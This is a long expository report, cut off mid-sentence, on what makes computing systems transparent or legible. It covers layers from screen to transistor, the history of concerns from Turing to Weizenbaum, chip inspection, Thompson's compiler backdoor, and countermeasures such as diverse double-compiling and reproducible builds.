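# What it means for a computing system to be transparent or legible

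## The question, the words and the layers of a computer

In the philosophy of computing, a computing system is transparent to the extent that people can see into it and understand what they see. The system may be a chip, a program, a store of data, or all of these working together. With permission and the right equipment, people can usually read the text of the program, the contents of memory, and the manual that explains each instruction. But even when every part is readable, there may be nobody who understands the whole system.

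An algorithm is a finite sequence of exactly defined steps, and the steps are simple and much alike. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, the philosopher Hajo Greif argues that such steps may favour transparency in principle, but in practice they build up into structures whose workings people find hard or impossible to understand. He calls it natural but naive to expect computer models to be the most transparent models there are.

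### Two opposite meanings of "transparent"

The word "transparent" has two nearly opposite uses in computing. In ordinary speech, a transparent process is open to view, but software engineers often use the word as praise for a component that goes unnoticed. The Network File System lets a person open files on a distant machine as though they were on the local disk. Engineers call it transparent because its users may never realise that a network is involved. The older File Transfer Protocol is considered less transparent because each user has to learn a separate program to fetch a file. Some file systems compress everything on saving and expand it on opening, which engineers also call transparent.

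Hiding a component's insides lets programmers rebuild them without breaking anything else, because nothing outside the component depends on them. But a system can hide its insides perfectly while nobody can find out what it is doing, so the engineers' sense of "transparent" doesn't help us ask whether people can understand a system. This report uses "transparent" to mean that people can see into a system and understand it.

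### Inspectable, legible, opaque

It is possible to see into a system without understanding it, so the two need separate words. A system is inspectable if there is a procedure for reading the states and rules that determine its output. It is inspectable in principle if the laws of physics and logic allow such a procedure, even if cost, time, secrecy or the limits of current tools prevent it. A system is legible if a given reader, with given time and tools, can use the results of inspection to answer a given question about it.

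A program of three lines is enough to show the gap. It works on two numbers, A and B.

1. Replace A with A + B.
2. Replace B with A − B.
3. Replace A with A − B.

The program uses only schoolbook arithmetic, and anyone can write down the state after each line, but most people could not say within ten seconds what it is for. If A starts at 19 and B at 23, A is 42 after the first line, B is 19 after the second, and A is 23 after the third, so the program swaps the two numbers. The program was inspectable from the start, but for the question of its purpose it became legible only after some work with a pencil. For the question "what happens to A in line 1?" it was legible at once. Nobody works through three million lines that way. Programs of that size lie far outside what Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, called the human window, the range of programs that people can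 both understand and carry out by hand.

So legibility depends on who is reading and why. Ronni Rosenberg's 1980 MIT master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, argues that incomprehensibility varies with the context and with the standard people apply, so it is not a property of a computer system in the way that colour is a property of an orange. Her example is an airline's reservation system, which might be clear to the clerks who use it and baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues in *Transparency is not binary* that transparency requires both truthful information in a comprehensible form and a population able to recognise and partly follow it. She also warns about governments and agencies that care only about the population and ask her how to make people trust AI, which can happen without the system becoming any more open.

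A system is opaque to a reader when it is not transparent to that reader. Paul Humphreys's much-cited definition likewise ties opacity to a particular agent at a particular time. A system can be opaque because the reader lacks access to it or because the reader doesn't understand it. The difference matters a great deal in practice, since publishing the code provides access but may do nothing for understanding.

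A black box is a system that an observer knows only by its inputs and outputs. The phrase goes back to wartime radar work at MIT, where engineers housed amplifiers and filters in black-speckled cases. Studying a box from outside is often enough to predict what it will do, but it cannot settle how the box works. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that indefinitely many internal arrangements of an electrical network can produce the same outward behaviour. People also use "black box" for a system that is fully open to inspection but too complicated to follow. This looser usage is common, but it blurs the distinction between hidden and complicated systems, and access to a system's internals does little to help if they were already visible.

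### One addition, from the screen to the transistor

Engineers describe a computer in layers, each built on the one below and mostly hiding it. The easiest way to learn the layers is to follow a single sum down through them.

A shopkeeper has 19 boxes in the front storeroom and 23 in the back. She types both numbers into a stock-keeping program, and the screen shows 42. The program is an application, which is software that people use directly for their own purposes. At this layer, the sum is a count of boxes.

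The layer beneath the application is its source code, the text that programmers wrote. It might include a line such as `total = front + back`, and someone who has never programmed could guess what the line does because its author chose helpful names. Before the program can run, another program, usually a compiler, translates the source code into machine code, a series of numbers that stand for processor instructions. These instructions are the fixed set of small operations (add, copy, compare, jump to another place in the program) that a particular kind of chip can carry out. On the Intel-compatible processors in many desktop computers, one instruction for adding two numbers already inside the chip takes up two bytes (a byte is eight binary digits), which engineers write as 01 D8. With the manufacturer's manual, a patient person can work out that 01 means "add" and D8 identifies the two slots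 in the chip that hold the numbers, but the bytes don't include the names "front" and "back", which the processor doesn't need.

The numbers are data, stored as patterns of binary digits in memory or on a disk. In eight digits, 19 is 00010011 and 23 is 00010111. An adding circuit in the processor combines them column by column from the right, carrying as in addition on paper. In the rightmost column, 1 plus 1 gives 0 with a carry of 1. In the next, 1 plus 1 plus the carried 1 gives 1 with a carry of 1. The final result is 00101010, which is 42 if a program treats the pattern as a number, or an asterisk if it treats the pattern as text.

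A few logic gates add each column. A logic gate is a small circuit whose output follows from its inputs by a fixed rule. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and an AND gate outputs 1 only when both are. In the rightmost column, XOR gives the digit to write down and AND gives the carry. The other columns need a few more gates because a carry comes in as well. Each gate consists of several transistors (six is usual for an AND gate), and a transistor is a switch that passes or blocks current depending on a voltage. At this level there are only high and low voltages, which represent numbers only if somebody has settled which voltage stands for 1.

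Each step down through the layers is precise, but the lower layers contain no reference to the boxes. Someone who recorded every voltage during the addition could check that the sum was right without learning that it concerned a storeroom. According to Greif, this is true in general, because the same small set of computational elements can make up very different higher operations, and different sets of elements can make up the same one. The properties of the elements therefore do not determine what the whole is doing. Joseph Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, made a related point about the bottom layer. Relays, vacuum tubes and transistors are logically equivalent, he argued, and the physical properties of a computer's components are "nearly irrelevant to its behavior". A reader can therefore have complete access to one layer and still not find the answer to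 their question there.

### Secrecy, training and scale

A reader can fail to understand a computer by looking at the wrong layer, but may still not understand it after choosing the right one. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell identifies three sources of opacity in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs adjust themselves to fit examples. Her division also applies to computers in general.

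The simplest source of opacity is secrecy. A firm or a state may keep its code secret to protect a commercial advantage or to stop people from gaming the system. Another source is lack of training, since most citizens cannot read code and would learn little from a published program. Burrell's remaining source is a mismatch between the mathematics of the computation and the scale and style of human reasoning. A learned spam filter may add up small weights for thousands of words, and an expert can look at every weight and still not find a reason why a message went to the junk folder. Greif cites Burrell for the stronger claim that in machine learning the demands of mathematical optimisation conflict with those of human interpretability.

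Secrecy and lack of training have known remedies, even if they are slow or unwelcome. Courts can order disclosure, and regulators can employ experts so that not every reader has to be one. Bryson suggests that documents linked directly to the code they describe can serve even where the public may not see the code, as long as trusted people check that the links work. None of these remedies solves the mismatch of scale, which is as bad for an expert with full access as for anyone else.

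A large program can become opaque because the people who knew why it was written the way it was have left. This common case does not fit neatly under any of the three headings.

### A short history of the worry

Discussion of machines that their makers cannot follow is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing (1950), who proposed the imitation game as a test of machine intelligence in the same paper, remarked that a person using a machine for ordinary computation aims to have a clear mental picture of its state at each moment, and that this takes a struggle. He expected no such picture for a machine that learns. Its teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict what the pupil will do. Turing saw this as a mark of the kind of machine he wanted to build, not as a cause for alarm. He added that most of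 the programs one could put into a machine would make it do things that people could make no sense of.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, was more worried. In 1960 he granted that people may, in principle, eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they can build. But that understanding might come years after the machine had finished its task, too late for criticism to matter.

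Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, quoted this passage in 1972 and argued that the situation it described had arrived. His examples were target-selection systems from the Vietnam War, Pentagon war games and the operating systems of some large computers. Teams wrote such systems over many years, patching as they went, and most of the original programmers had left by the time the systems came into use. After that, no single person or small group understood how the systems worked. People made decisions by rules that "no one knows explicitly", and the rules became nearly impossible to change because any substantial alteration was likely to break the whole system. None of this involved machine learning, since people had written all the code.

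Weizenbaum developed this worry in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Bruce Buchanan (1976) conceded that programs are not easily understood, which he took to be the main point of the ninth chapter, and called this a great shortcoming. But he thought researchers were well aware of the problem and could do something about it. He argued that a program is less dangerous if it can show its line of reasoning from problem to solution and if users can question its assumptions and methods. Buchanan was not neutral, since he had co-authored the paper on Dendral, a chemistry program that Weizenbaum had held up as a good example in 1972 because users could judge its knowledge against an explicit theory.

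The two men were closer on this than the tone of the review suggests. Weizenbaum also wrote that "incomprehensibility is not a necessary property of even huge computer systems", a line quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, an article on ELIZA and its successors. He thought the comprehensible ones could be understood because they model very robust theories. Rosenberg, whose thesis he supervised, worked this out for MACSYMA, an enormous program for solving calculus problems. Its users don't need to know anything about the code, because they can use the mathematics to catch its mistakes. She also saw that the theory can show that an answer is wrong but gives little help in finding the code responsible, which may itself be largely incomprehensible. MACSYMA is therefore legible to someone checking its answers but may be quite illegible to someone who has to repair it.

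By 2013 the question had moved to artificial intelligence. In *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the safety of advanced AI, Luke Muehlhauser described what he took to be a common view. In this view, testing a black box gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, but a system that people can inspect allows further checks, in some cases a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. It also holds that many of the most useful methods, including neural networks, are among the least transparent, while systems built from explicit logical statements are more transparent.

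Muehlhauser then questioned this view himself. He thought 200 logical rules may well be more transparent than a 200-node Bayesian network (a web of linked probabilities), but he doubted that the advantage survives at 100,000 of each, when one can at least query the network for the probability it gives to a particular claim. Complete access doesn't guarantee transparency either. He thought a computer emulation of a whole human brain, had anyone been able to build one in 2013, would have been mostly a black box, even with all of it stored and searchable. He also asked how much of a system's transparency depends on the system and how much on the interface through which people look at it. As an example of the harm a bad interface can do, he cited Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that American forces shot down partly because of an unclear display aboard the USS *Vincennes*.

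## Can hardware be inspected in full?

Muehlhauser assumed that every part of his emulated brain could be searched, but still considered it opaque because he doubted that we would understand it. For digital hardware, there is an argument that complete access is always possible in principle. It rests on three premises: a digital machine is always in one of a finite number of distinct states, an observer can read and copy each part of that state exactly, and each change from one state to the next follows a known rule. Anyone who has the present state, the rule and any outside inputs can then work out every later state, so an observer can access everything that determines the output.

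A finite system can still have a very large number of possible states. The MOS 6502, a 1975 processor used in many early home computers, can directly address 64 kilobytes of memory. That is 524,288 binary digits, or bits, which can form 2 to the power of 524,288 different patterns. Nobody could list them all, but an inspector only has to record the pattern the memory holds now, which takes 64 kilobytes. It matters more that the states are distinct. The mercury in a thermometer can stand at any height, so every reading is slightly rounded. A bit has only two values, so a roughly correct measurement is enough to read it exactly.

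Transistors, however, work with continuously varying voltages, so designers have to create the distinct states. They assign one range of voltages to 0 and another to 1, leave a gap between them, and add a clock, a regular electrical pulse that makes the circuits wait until the signals have settled. The first premise is true of a chip as long as its voltages are outside the gap when the circuits use them.

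### Rebuilding the 6502 from photographs

Three enthusiasts applied the argument to a real chip, the 6502. By 2009 many programmers knew its instructions, but almost nobody except its designers knew how the silicon carried them out. The paper designs were long gone, according to Russ Cox's essay *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*. Greg James, Barry Silverman and Brian Silverman collected some old chips and dissolved the packages with sulfuric acid to expose the die, the piece of silicon inside. The die measures 4 by 3.5 millimetres, as Archaeology's *"Digital archaeologists" excavate the microprocessor* reports.

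James, Silverman and Silverman (2010) describe the next steps in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*. They photographed the surface through a microscope, stripped the chip down to its base layer, photographed it again and aligned the two images. From these they drew the outline of every conducting region in every layer. They then used simple geometric rules to work out the circuit from the outlines. For example, a gate wire crossing a conducting strip of the base layer forms a transistor. The drawing had over 20,000 components, and the team found and corrected eight errors.

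The result was a list of 3,510 transistors and their connections. According to Visual6502's *F.A.Q*, the work took one person six weeks of spare time, not counting the many months spent on the simulator. Tracing by software had failed because dirt, damage and ambiguous features meant that correcting the output took longer than drawing by hand.

The simulator tracks the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run Donkey Kong and Space Invaders. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) used it to try out the methods of neuroscience on a system that people already understand, and put its output at roughly 1.5 gigabytes of state information per second. This chip can therefore be inspected almost in full. The team that built the simulator recovered the chip's rule from the chip itself, which is safer than relying on the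 documents because a manufacturer's schematics can differ from what the factory built.

The exception is a handful of instructions that the manufacturer never defined. Every 6502 instruction begins with a one-byte operation code, which allows 256 codes, and programmers found that many of the unassigned ones do something. *6502 Unsupported Opcodes*, a page on the VisualChips wiki, explains that some have logically predictable effects, which the simulator reproduces. Others make two parts of the circuit push the same wire towards opposite values, or make the chip read a wire that nothing is driving. The voltage may then fall between the levels for 0 and 1, and the result can vary from chip to chip, so no deterministic simulator could be accurate for every chip. The simulator uses crude rules for these cases. If power and ground meet, it treats the wire as grounded, and if two undriven regions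 join, the one with more components sets the voltage.

For those instructions, the first and third premises both fail. Inspection is still possible, because people can also measure voltages and charges, and the recovered data include transistor strengths that a finer model could use. But the inspector is then working outside the digital description and loses its guarantee that an approximate reading gives the exact value.

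### From thousands of transistors to billions

The 6502 has about 250 transistors per square millimetre. Advanced chips have more than 100 million (Paul Scherrer Institute, 2024, *New X-ray world record*), about 400,000 times as many. At six weeks for 3,510 transistors, a person would need over 300,000 years to trace a chip with ten billion. The features of advanced chips are also far too small for an ordinary microscope, and their wiring runs through more than 15 stacked layers. Visual6502 accepts requests only for chips with one or two metal layers, made before about 1985.

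The established way to examine a modern chip is to grind or cut away one thin layer at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. This resolves details of a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), but it destroys the chip. X-rays pass through much more material than electrons do, but no lens can focus them finely enough. Researchers therefore use a technique called ptychography, in which they move the sample through an X-ray beam in steps smaller than the beam's width and record the pattern of scattered rays at each step. Because the lit spots overlap, each part of the sample contributes to several patterns, and an algorithm can look for the one structure that fits them all. Turning the sample and repeating the scan adds the third dimension.

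The method needs a synchrotron, a building-sized accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. In *The Naked Chip*, Levi and Aeppli (2022) describe using the Swiss Light Source, the synchrotron of the Paul Scherrer Institute. They first cut a cylinder 10 micrometres wide out of an Intel processor bought in a shop for about $50. With a later instrument, they could tilt the chip in the beam instead of cutting out a sample. As a test, they put a small flaw into the design file for one wiring layer, and the mismatch was obvious when they compared the altered file with the image of the real chip.

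For years the resolution stayed near 15 nanometres, until the team at the institute found that the beam was wobbling. They replaced each long exposure with many short ones, worked out where the beam had been from the differences between the images, and added up only the images that matched, which gave a resolution of 4 nanometres. Their sample, less than 5 micrometres across, came from a commercial chip, which Tom's Hardware's *Researchers detail revolutionary new X-ray tech for seeing inside computer chips* identifies as an AMD Ryzen processor. The scan took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024), and an upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory cut this to one hour.

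Few chip makers have a synchrotron at hand. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology instead used a converted electron microscope, whose beam produces X-rays by striking a thin platinum layer on the back of the chip. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports that they imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of an older chip in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours with their previous detector. They first had to thin the chip to six circuit layers. The table compares these results with the infrared method that Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, developed for chip owners and describes in *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* (2024) on his blog, bunniestudios.

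| Method | Smallest detail | Region | Time | Condition of the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchrotron, coarse scan (Levi and Aeppli) | 500 nm | square, 0.3 mm a side | 30 hours | whole |
| Synchrotron, fine scan (Levi and Aeppli) | 19 nm | 40 µm wide | 60 hours | whole |
| Synchrotron, 2024 record (Paul Scherrer Institute) | 4 nm | under 5 µm wide | 40 hours | sample cut out |
| Laboratory X-rays (Fonseca and colleagues) | 75–80 nm | about 1,200 µm³ | just over 10 hours | thinned |
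| Infrared light (bunniestudios) | about 1 µm | whole chip | minutes | in place on its circuit board |

Nobody has combined the finest detail with the largest area. Levi and Aeppli write that their instrument could scan a chip 1.2 centimetres square at its highest resolution, but that this would be impractical. It would take about 600 years at the pace of their fine scan. They also expect brighter sources and better optics to increase the flow of X-rays 10,000-fold one day. If scanning times fell in proportion, the 600 years would become about three weeks. The obstacles are therefore cost and time, which don't rule out full inspection in principle.

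### What an owner can check

An inspector who destroys a chip to examine it has to assume that other chips from the same factory match it. This assumption is reasonable for accidental faults but poor if someone may have tampered with a few chips on purpose. The owner of a password device wants to know about the chip inside it, and examining a different chip can't rule out tampering with the owner's chip.

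Huang's method works because silicon is transparent to infrared light with a wavelength of about 1,000 nanometres or more. A lightly modified camera can photograph the circuitry through the back of a chip that is already on its board. The wavelength limits the detail, so the images show blocks of circuitry and, on older chips, single logic gates, but no individual wires. On bunniestudios, Huang reports that he has a reasonable chance of counting all the gates on chips made with a 130-nanometre process. At 22 nanometres, a gate may cover only a few pixels, and he can rule out more than a couple of dozen hidden one-bit storage circuits.

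He combines infrared imaging with a test that nearly every chip already passes at the factory. Designers link the chip's internal storage cells into a long string called a scan chain. The tester shifts a pattern of bits in, lets the circuits act on it briefly, and shifts the result out. This finds manufacturing faults well, but a saboteur could add circuitry that detects the test and gives correct answers while it runs. That circuitry needs gates, and the infrared image limits how many could be hidden. The combined method gives high confidence but not certainty, because neither the image nor the test patterns cover everything.

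Infrared inspection can limit how much memory could be hidden in a chip. In *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), Huang describes a hidden memory of a few kilobytes that responds only after a program sends a secret sequence of words. Software checks could not realistically find it, and the chip's size and power use would not reveal it, but under infrared light even the smallest memory block is easy to see. Someone who could alter the factory's memory designs might still add an extra row, and Huang puts the odds of spotting that at about even. He concludes that inspection lowers the limit on hidden memory from several kilobytes to a few dozen bytes.

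Owners can rarely do even this much, because manufacturers keep the test patterns secret and often seal the scan chain permanently before the chip leaves the factory. Many microcontrollers, the small computers inside appliances, also have a lock that stops anyone from reading out the firmware, the program stored in the device. Companies could choose to remove each of these obstacles. Baochip, an open-source hardware company whose team includes Huang, sells a $9.50 board with a chip in a package suited to infrared inspection. Most, but not all, of the design files are public, and part of the silicon belongs to another firm's product, which shares the chip and is switched off.

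### Lookalikes, probes and stray particles

Even when nothing is kept secret, a complete image of a chip may leave out something that matters. Manufacturers dope silicon, adding traces of other elements to control how each region conducts. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) proposed sabotage that alters only the doping. The wires and shapes stay the same, so an inspector who compared the chip with its design using the expected instruments would see no difference. But Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, built a test chip on the same principle and found that an electron microscope or ion beam can reveal the kind of doping, because differently doped areas charge up differently.

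Chips also differ in ways that nobody intended. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Uncover "Mouse Bite" Defects Inside Computer Chips* reports that researchers at Cornell University have imaged atomic-scale flaws in transistors, whose channels may now be only 15 to 18 atoms wide. No two such transistors are alike in every atom. These differences usually don't matter for inspecting digital states, since a slightly rough channel still switches on and off. But if a flaw slows a transistor so much that its signal arrives after the clock pulse, predictions from the wiring diagram will be wrong even if the diagram is correct.

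Measuring a circuit can also disturb it. A probe touching a wire draws a little current from it, and strong X-rays can deform a chip. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz, 2025) describes imaging a chip while it runs as still a "future possibility". But the gap between the voltages for 0 and 1 protects bits during inspection as well as in normal operation. A probe that shifts a voltage slightly, without pushing it into the gap, leaves the bit unchanged. Each cell of a DRAM chip, the usual kind of main memory, stores its bit as a tiny electric charge. Reading the cell drains the charge, but even then no information is lost, because the chip copies the bit exactly and writes it back.

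A cosmic ray or a particle from radioactive material in a chip's packaging can deposit enough charge in the chip to turn a 0 into a 1. In 2003 a voting computer in Schaerbeek, Belgium, gave a candidate 4,096 votes too many, exactly the error that results when the thirteenth binary digit of a count flips from 0 to 1. Investigators found no fault in the program, and running it again gave the right total. A stray particle became the favoured explanation, though nobody could prove it.

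Here the third premise fails for a single run, since no rule an engineer could write down would have predicted the flip. Inspection by replay, in which somebody restores the starting state and runs the machine again, therefore doesn't work. The second premise still holds, because after the flip the memory is in a definite state that an observer could have read at the time. A full recording of the run would have caught the error, but recording one bit for each of ten billion transistors, three billion times a second, would produce nearly four billion gigabytes every second. In practice, engineers add check bits to important memory, which let the machine detect and correct most flips without recording the run.

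### The quantum computer

The failures described so far have been local or practical, but physical law rules out reading the state of a quantum computer. Its basic unit, the qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, which physicists write α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The numbers α and β can vary continuously, and the later steps of the computation depend on them. Measuring the qubit gives only 0, with probability |α|², or 1, with probability |β|², and leaves the qubit in whichever state came up, so the original combination is lost.

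The remedy that works for DRAM would be to copy the qubit first and measure the copy. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and independently Dennis Dieks, proved in 1982 that no machine can do this for an unknown state. Suppose a machine copies the two plain values correctly, turning |0⟩ and a blank into |0⟩|0⟩, and |1⟩ and a blank into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine's effect on a combination is the same combination of its separate effects. From α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ it must produce

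α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩.

Two true copies would be (α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩), which multiplies out to

α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩.

The two expressions are equal only if αβ is zero, meaning the qubit started as a plain 0 or 1. Better instruments wouldn't help, because the proof doesn't depend on which instruments are used.

Much of a quantum computer can still be inspected. Its control electronics are ordinary hardware, and anyone with access can read the list of operations it is to perform. An inspector who knows the starting state and the operations can calculate what the state should be at each step. The calculation grows steeply with the number of qubits, and 50 qubits already require about a million billion numbers like α and β, but its size doesn't rule out inspection in principle. Physicists can also prepare the same state many times, measure it in different ways and estimate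 the numbers from the statistics. However, the calculation describes an ideal machine, and the statistics describe an average over many runs. Neither method shows the state in one particular run, including any errors that occurred.

Engineers can still catch many of those errors while the machine is running. They spread the information in one qubit over a group of qubits and repeatedly measure whether qubits in the group match. The results help locate an error but give no information about α and β, because a check that revealed them would destroy the state it was supposed to protect.

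## What reading the source code shows

Most people who want to know what a computer is doing read the source code if they can get it, rather than opening the chip or recording its memory, because source code is the one layer that people write for other people to read. But the processor never runs the source code. A compiler translates it into machine code, and a linker joins the pieces into one file, the executable. When somebody starts the program, the operating system copies the executable into memory, often with libraries, which are files of ready-made code that many programs share. The running program is called a process, and it consists of machine code in memory and the data it is working on.

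The executable depends on the source but also on the compiler and its settings, and the process depends on the executable but also on the libraries and inputs of that particular machine. Someone who has read the source of the shopkeeper's stock-keeping program knows what `total = front + back` should do, but not whether the file on the shopkeeper's disk came from that source or whether the compiler translated the line correctly. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, counts an executable as corresponding to its source only if it always behaves as the source specifies on a properly working machine, and the source text alone cannot establish that it does.

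### Thompson's compiler

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson showed how a compiler could make a program behave differently from its source code without leaving a trace in any source text.

Ken Thompson's "Reflections on Trusting Trust" begins with a puzzle from his student days, which was to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such programs exist, and they can include any amount of extra material, which they also copy.

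His next example was the C compiler, which is written in C, so each version compiles the next. Suppose programmers want `\v` to stand for a vertical tab, which has the character code 11, just as `\n` stands for a new line. Somebody has to write 11 into the compiler's source once, compile it and install the result. The installed compiler then translates `\v` as 11, so they can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. The source now defines `\v` as `\v`. The number 11 remains only in the executable, and each recompilation copies it into the new one.

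Thompson then combined the two ideas. He altered the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password known to him. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both alterations into the new executable. After compiling this source once and installing the result, he could delete the alterations from the source, and the installed compiler would still produce corrupted compilers and login programs from clean source.

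The argument can be set out in four steps.

1. A computer runs machine code, and what that code does depends on the compiler as well as on the source.
2. A compiler's executable can contain behaviour that its own source does not describe.
3. Such a compiler can insert behaviour into the programs it compiles, including every later version of itself.
4. Therefore reading source code, even that of the compiler, can never establish by itself what a program will do.

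The `\v` example is a harmless case of step 2, which makes that step hard to deny. But an executable can show signs of tampering, so Thompson's broader conclusion, that people can't trust any code they did not totally create themselves, doesn't follow. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes on the lecture, Thompson confirmed that he had carried out the attack internally. A bug in the back door made the compiler's executable grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. Someone in another department noticed the growth, rebuilt the compiler from assembly language, a readable form of machine code, and unknowingly removed the back door.

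### How far down the doubt goes

Reading the compiler's machine code requires a program to display it, and some compiler produced that program too. Thompson said he could also have attacked the assembler, the loader or the microcode, a layer of built-in instructions inside many processors. Laboratories can photograph the circuits below the microcode, but the microscopes they use also depend on software.

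Thompson thought such attacks would become harder to detect at each lower level, but Wheeler points out that they also become harder to carry out. A compiler processes the whole text of the login program, so an attacker can easily program it to look for that text. A tool for making hardware works at a much lower level of description, where the right target is hard to recognise and alter usefully. Wheeler therefore considers hardware that secretly corrupts later hardware much less likely, though he doesn't dismiss it for integrated circuits. The regress has no natural end, but an attacker has to corrupt every tool that a checker might use and make the corruptions agree with each other.

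### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler's reply to Thompson exploits this weakness. Henry Spencer suggested the idea in a very short posting in 1998, and Wheeler named it diverse double-compiling. The method requires a separate trusted compiler, the executable of the suspect compiler, its supposed source, and the source of its "parent", the compiler that supposedly compiled it. The parent is often an earlier version of the same compiler.

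1. Repeat the process that supposedly produced the suspect compiler, and check that the result is the same. A corrupted compiler can pass this test, but a failure reveals that the checker has the wrong versions or settings.
2. Compile the parent's source with the trusted compiler.
3. Use the resulting program to compile the suspect compiler's source.
4. Compare the result with the suspect executable, bit by bit.

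The program from step 2 will look different from the original parent, because different compilers translate the same source code into different instructions. But if both follow the same source, they should behave alike, and compilers that behave alike produce identical output from identical input. An exact match in step 4 therefore means the suspect compiler corresponds to its source. If the suspect contains a back door that its source lacks, the new copy won't have it, so the files will differ.

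Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including the large industrial compiler GCC and a small one with a deliberate back door. The trusted compiler can be slow, and can even contain bugs or malicious code, as long as they don't affect these particular compilations. Whoever runs the check also has to trust the machine and the program that compares the files.

Somebody still has to read the source, because a match shows only that source and executable agree. Reading only the latest version can miss a back door. An attacker could add self-copying code to the source of version 2 and delete it from version 3. If version 2 compiled version 3, the back door would survive in version 3's executable. Wheeler's safest remedy is to repeat the check for every release before anyone compiles with it.

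### Starting from 357 bytes

A trusted compiler is usually a large program, and few people have read one in full. Guix, a system for building and installing free software, instead starts from a program small enough to check by hand. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes a chain of builds that begins with a single 357-byte program and leads to more than 22,000 packages.

This program, hex0, reads a text in which each pair of characters represents one byte, skips the comments, and writes out the bytes. The instruction 01 D8 would appear in the text as "01 D8", perhaps with a note that it adds two numbers. The text and the machine code match pair by pair, so Guix counts the 357 bytes as source code. Hex0 builds a slightly more capable program called hex1, and several steps later the chain reaches Mes, which includes a C compiler. The builders can then compile the usual C tools.

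A patient person can read all 357 bytes of hex0. But hex0 needs an operating-system kernel to run, and the kernel Guix used in 2023 was about 25 megabytes, roughly 70,000 times larger. Users also have to trust the processor, and someone still has to read the later source code in the chain.

### Proofs about code

Mathematical proof can replace some of this trust. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues developed CompCert, a C compiler, along with a computer-checked proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the source prescribes, as long as the C language gives that source a definite meaning. The proof covers the compiler's algorithm, but an ordinary compiler still has to turn CompCert into an executable, and Thompson's attack could happen at that step.

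In 2009, the developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, proved that its C code meets a mathematical specification, but they had to assume that the compiler was correct. Later work removed that assumption for one family of processors by proving that the machine code matches the C code. If a corrupted compiler changed what the kernel does, this proof would fail. Users still have to trust the proof-checking software, the start-up code and the mathematical description of the processor. The specification may also fail to capture what people wanted.

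### Rebuilding what others compiled

Most users install executables that somebody else compiled, and an attacker who breaks into the machine that compiles them can tamper with the result without a technique as elaborate as Thompson's. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and instructions can produce a copy that is identical bit for bit. Independent groups can then rebuild a program and check whether they get the file that users receive.

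When two builds of the same source differ, the cause is usually trivial, according to *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), a talk about checking Debian, a large volunteer-run Linux distribution. Compilers and packaging tools write the time of day or the name of a folder into their output. In May 2026 Debian's release managers announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that Debian must ship reproducible packages. They now block new packages that are not reproducible and existing ones that stop being reproducible, though they allow exceptions.

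The table sets Levsen's figures beside two studies that Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the practice, summarised in July.

| Software | Rebuilt identically |
|---|---|
| Debian's next release, packages for any processor (Levsen) | 98.3% |
| Debian's next release, packages for 64-bit Intel-compatible PCs (Levsen) | 97.2% |
| Debian's current release, packages for the same PCs (Levsen) | 95.6% |
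| Android apps from F-Droid, all identical when first published (Reproducible Builds) | about 78% |
| Popular Python packages, with two rebuilding tools (Reproducible Builds) | 15.4% and 19.1% |

Debian's volunteers have worked on the problem for 12 years, and they record the environment they build each package in. The low figures for Python don't imply that four packages in five contain sabotage. After filtering out differences they considered harmless, the researchers could match 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that used equivalent source. The Android figure shows that the ability to check can be lost over time. Researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had already confirmed as reproducible, and 17% would no longer build, mostly because other software they needed had disappeared.

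Reproducible builds don't by themselves solve the problem Thompson described, because everyone who rebuilds with the same corrupted compiler will get the same corrupted file. Users also have to trust whoever does the rebuilding. Levsen urged his audience to set up their own servers so that people would not have to put all their trust in him.

### When the published source is the wrong one

Even a perfect match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source the builders used, which may not be the source the public reads. In 2024 an attacker exploited this gap in XZ Utils, a set of compression programs that most Linux systems include. The project kept its code in a public repository, where anyone could follow each change, but Linux distributions usually compiled it from release archives. The attacker, who had become one of the project's maintainers, added a build script to the archives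 that was not in the repository. During compilation the script extracted machine code from files that looked like test data and put it into a library.

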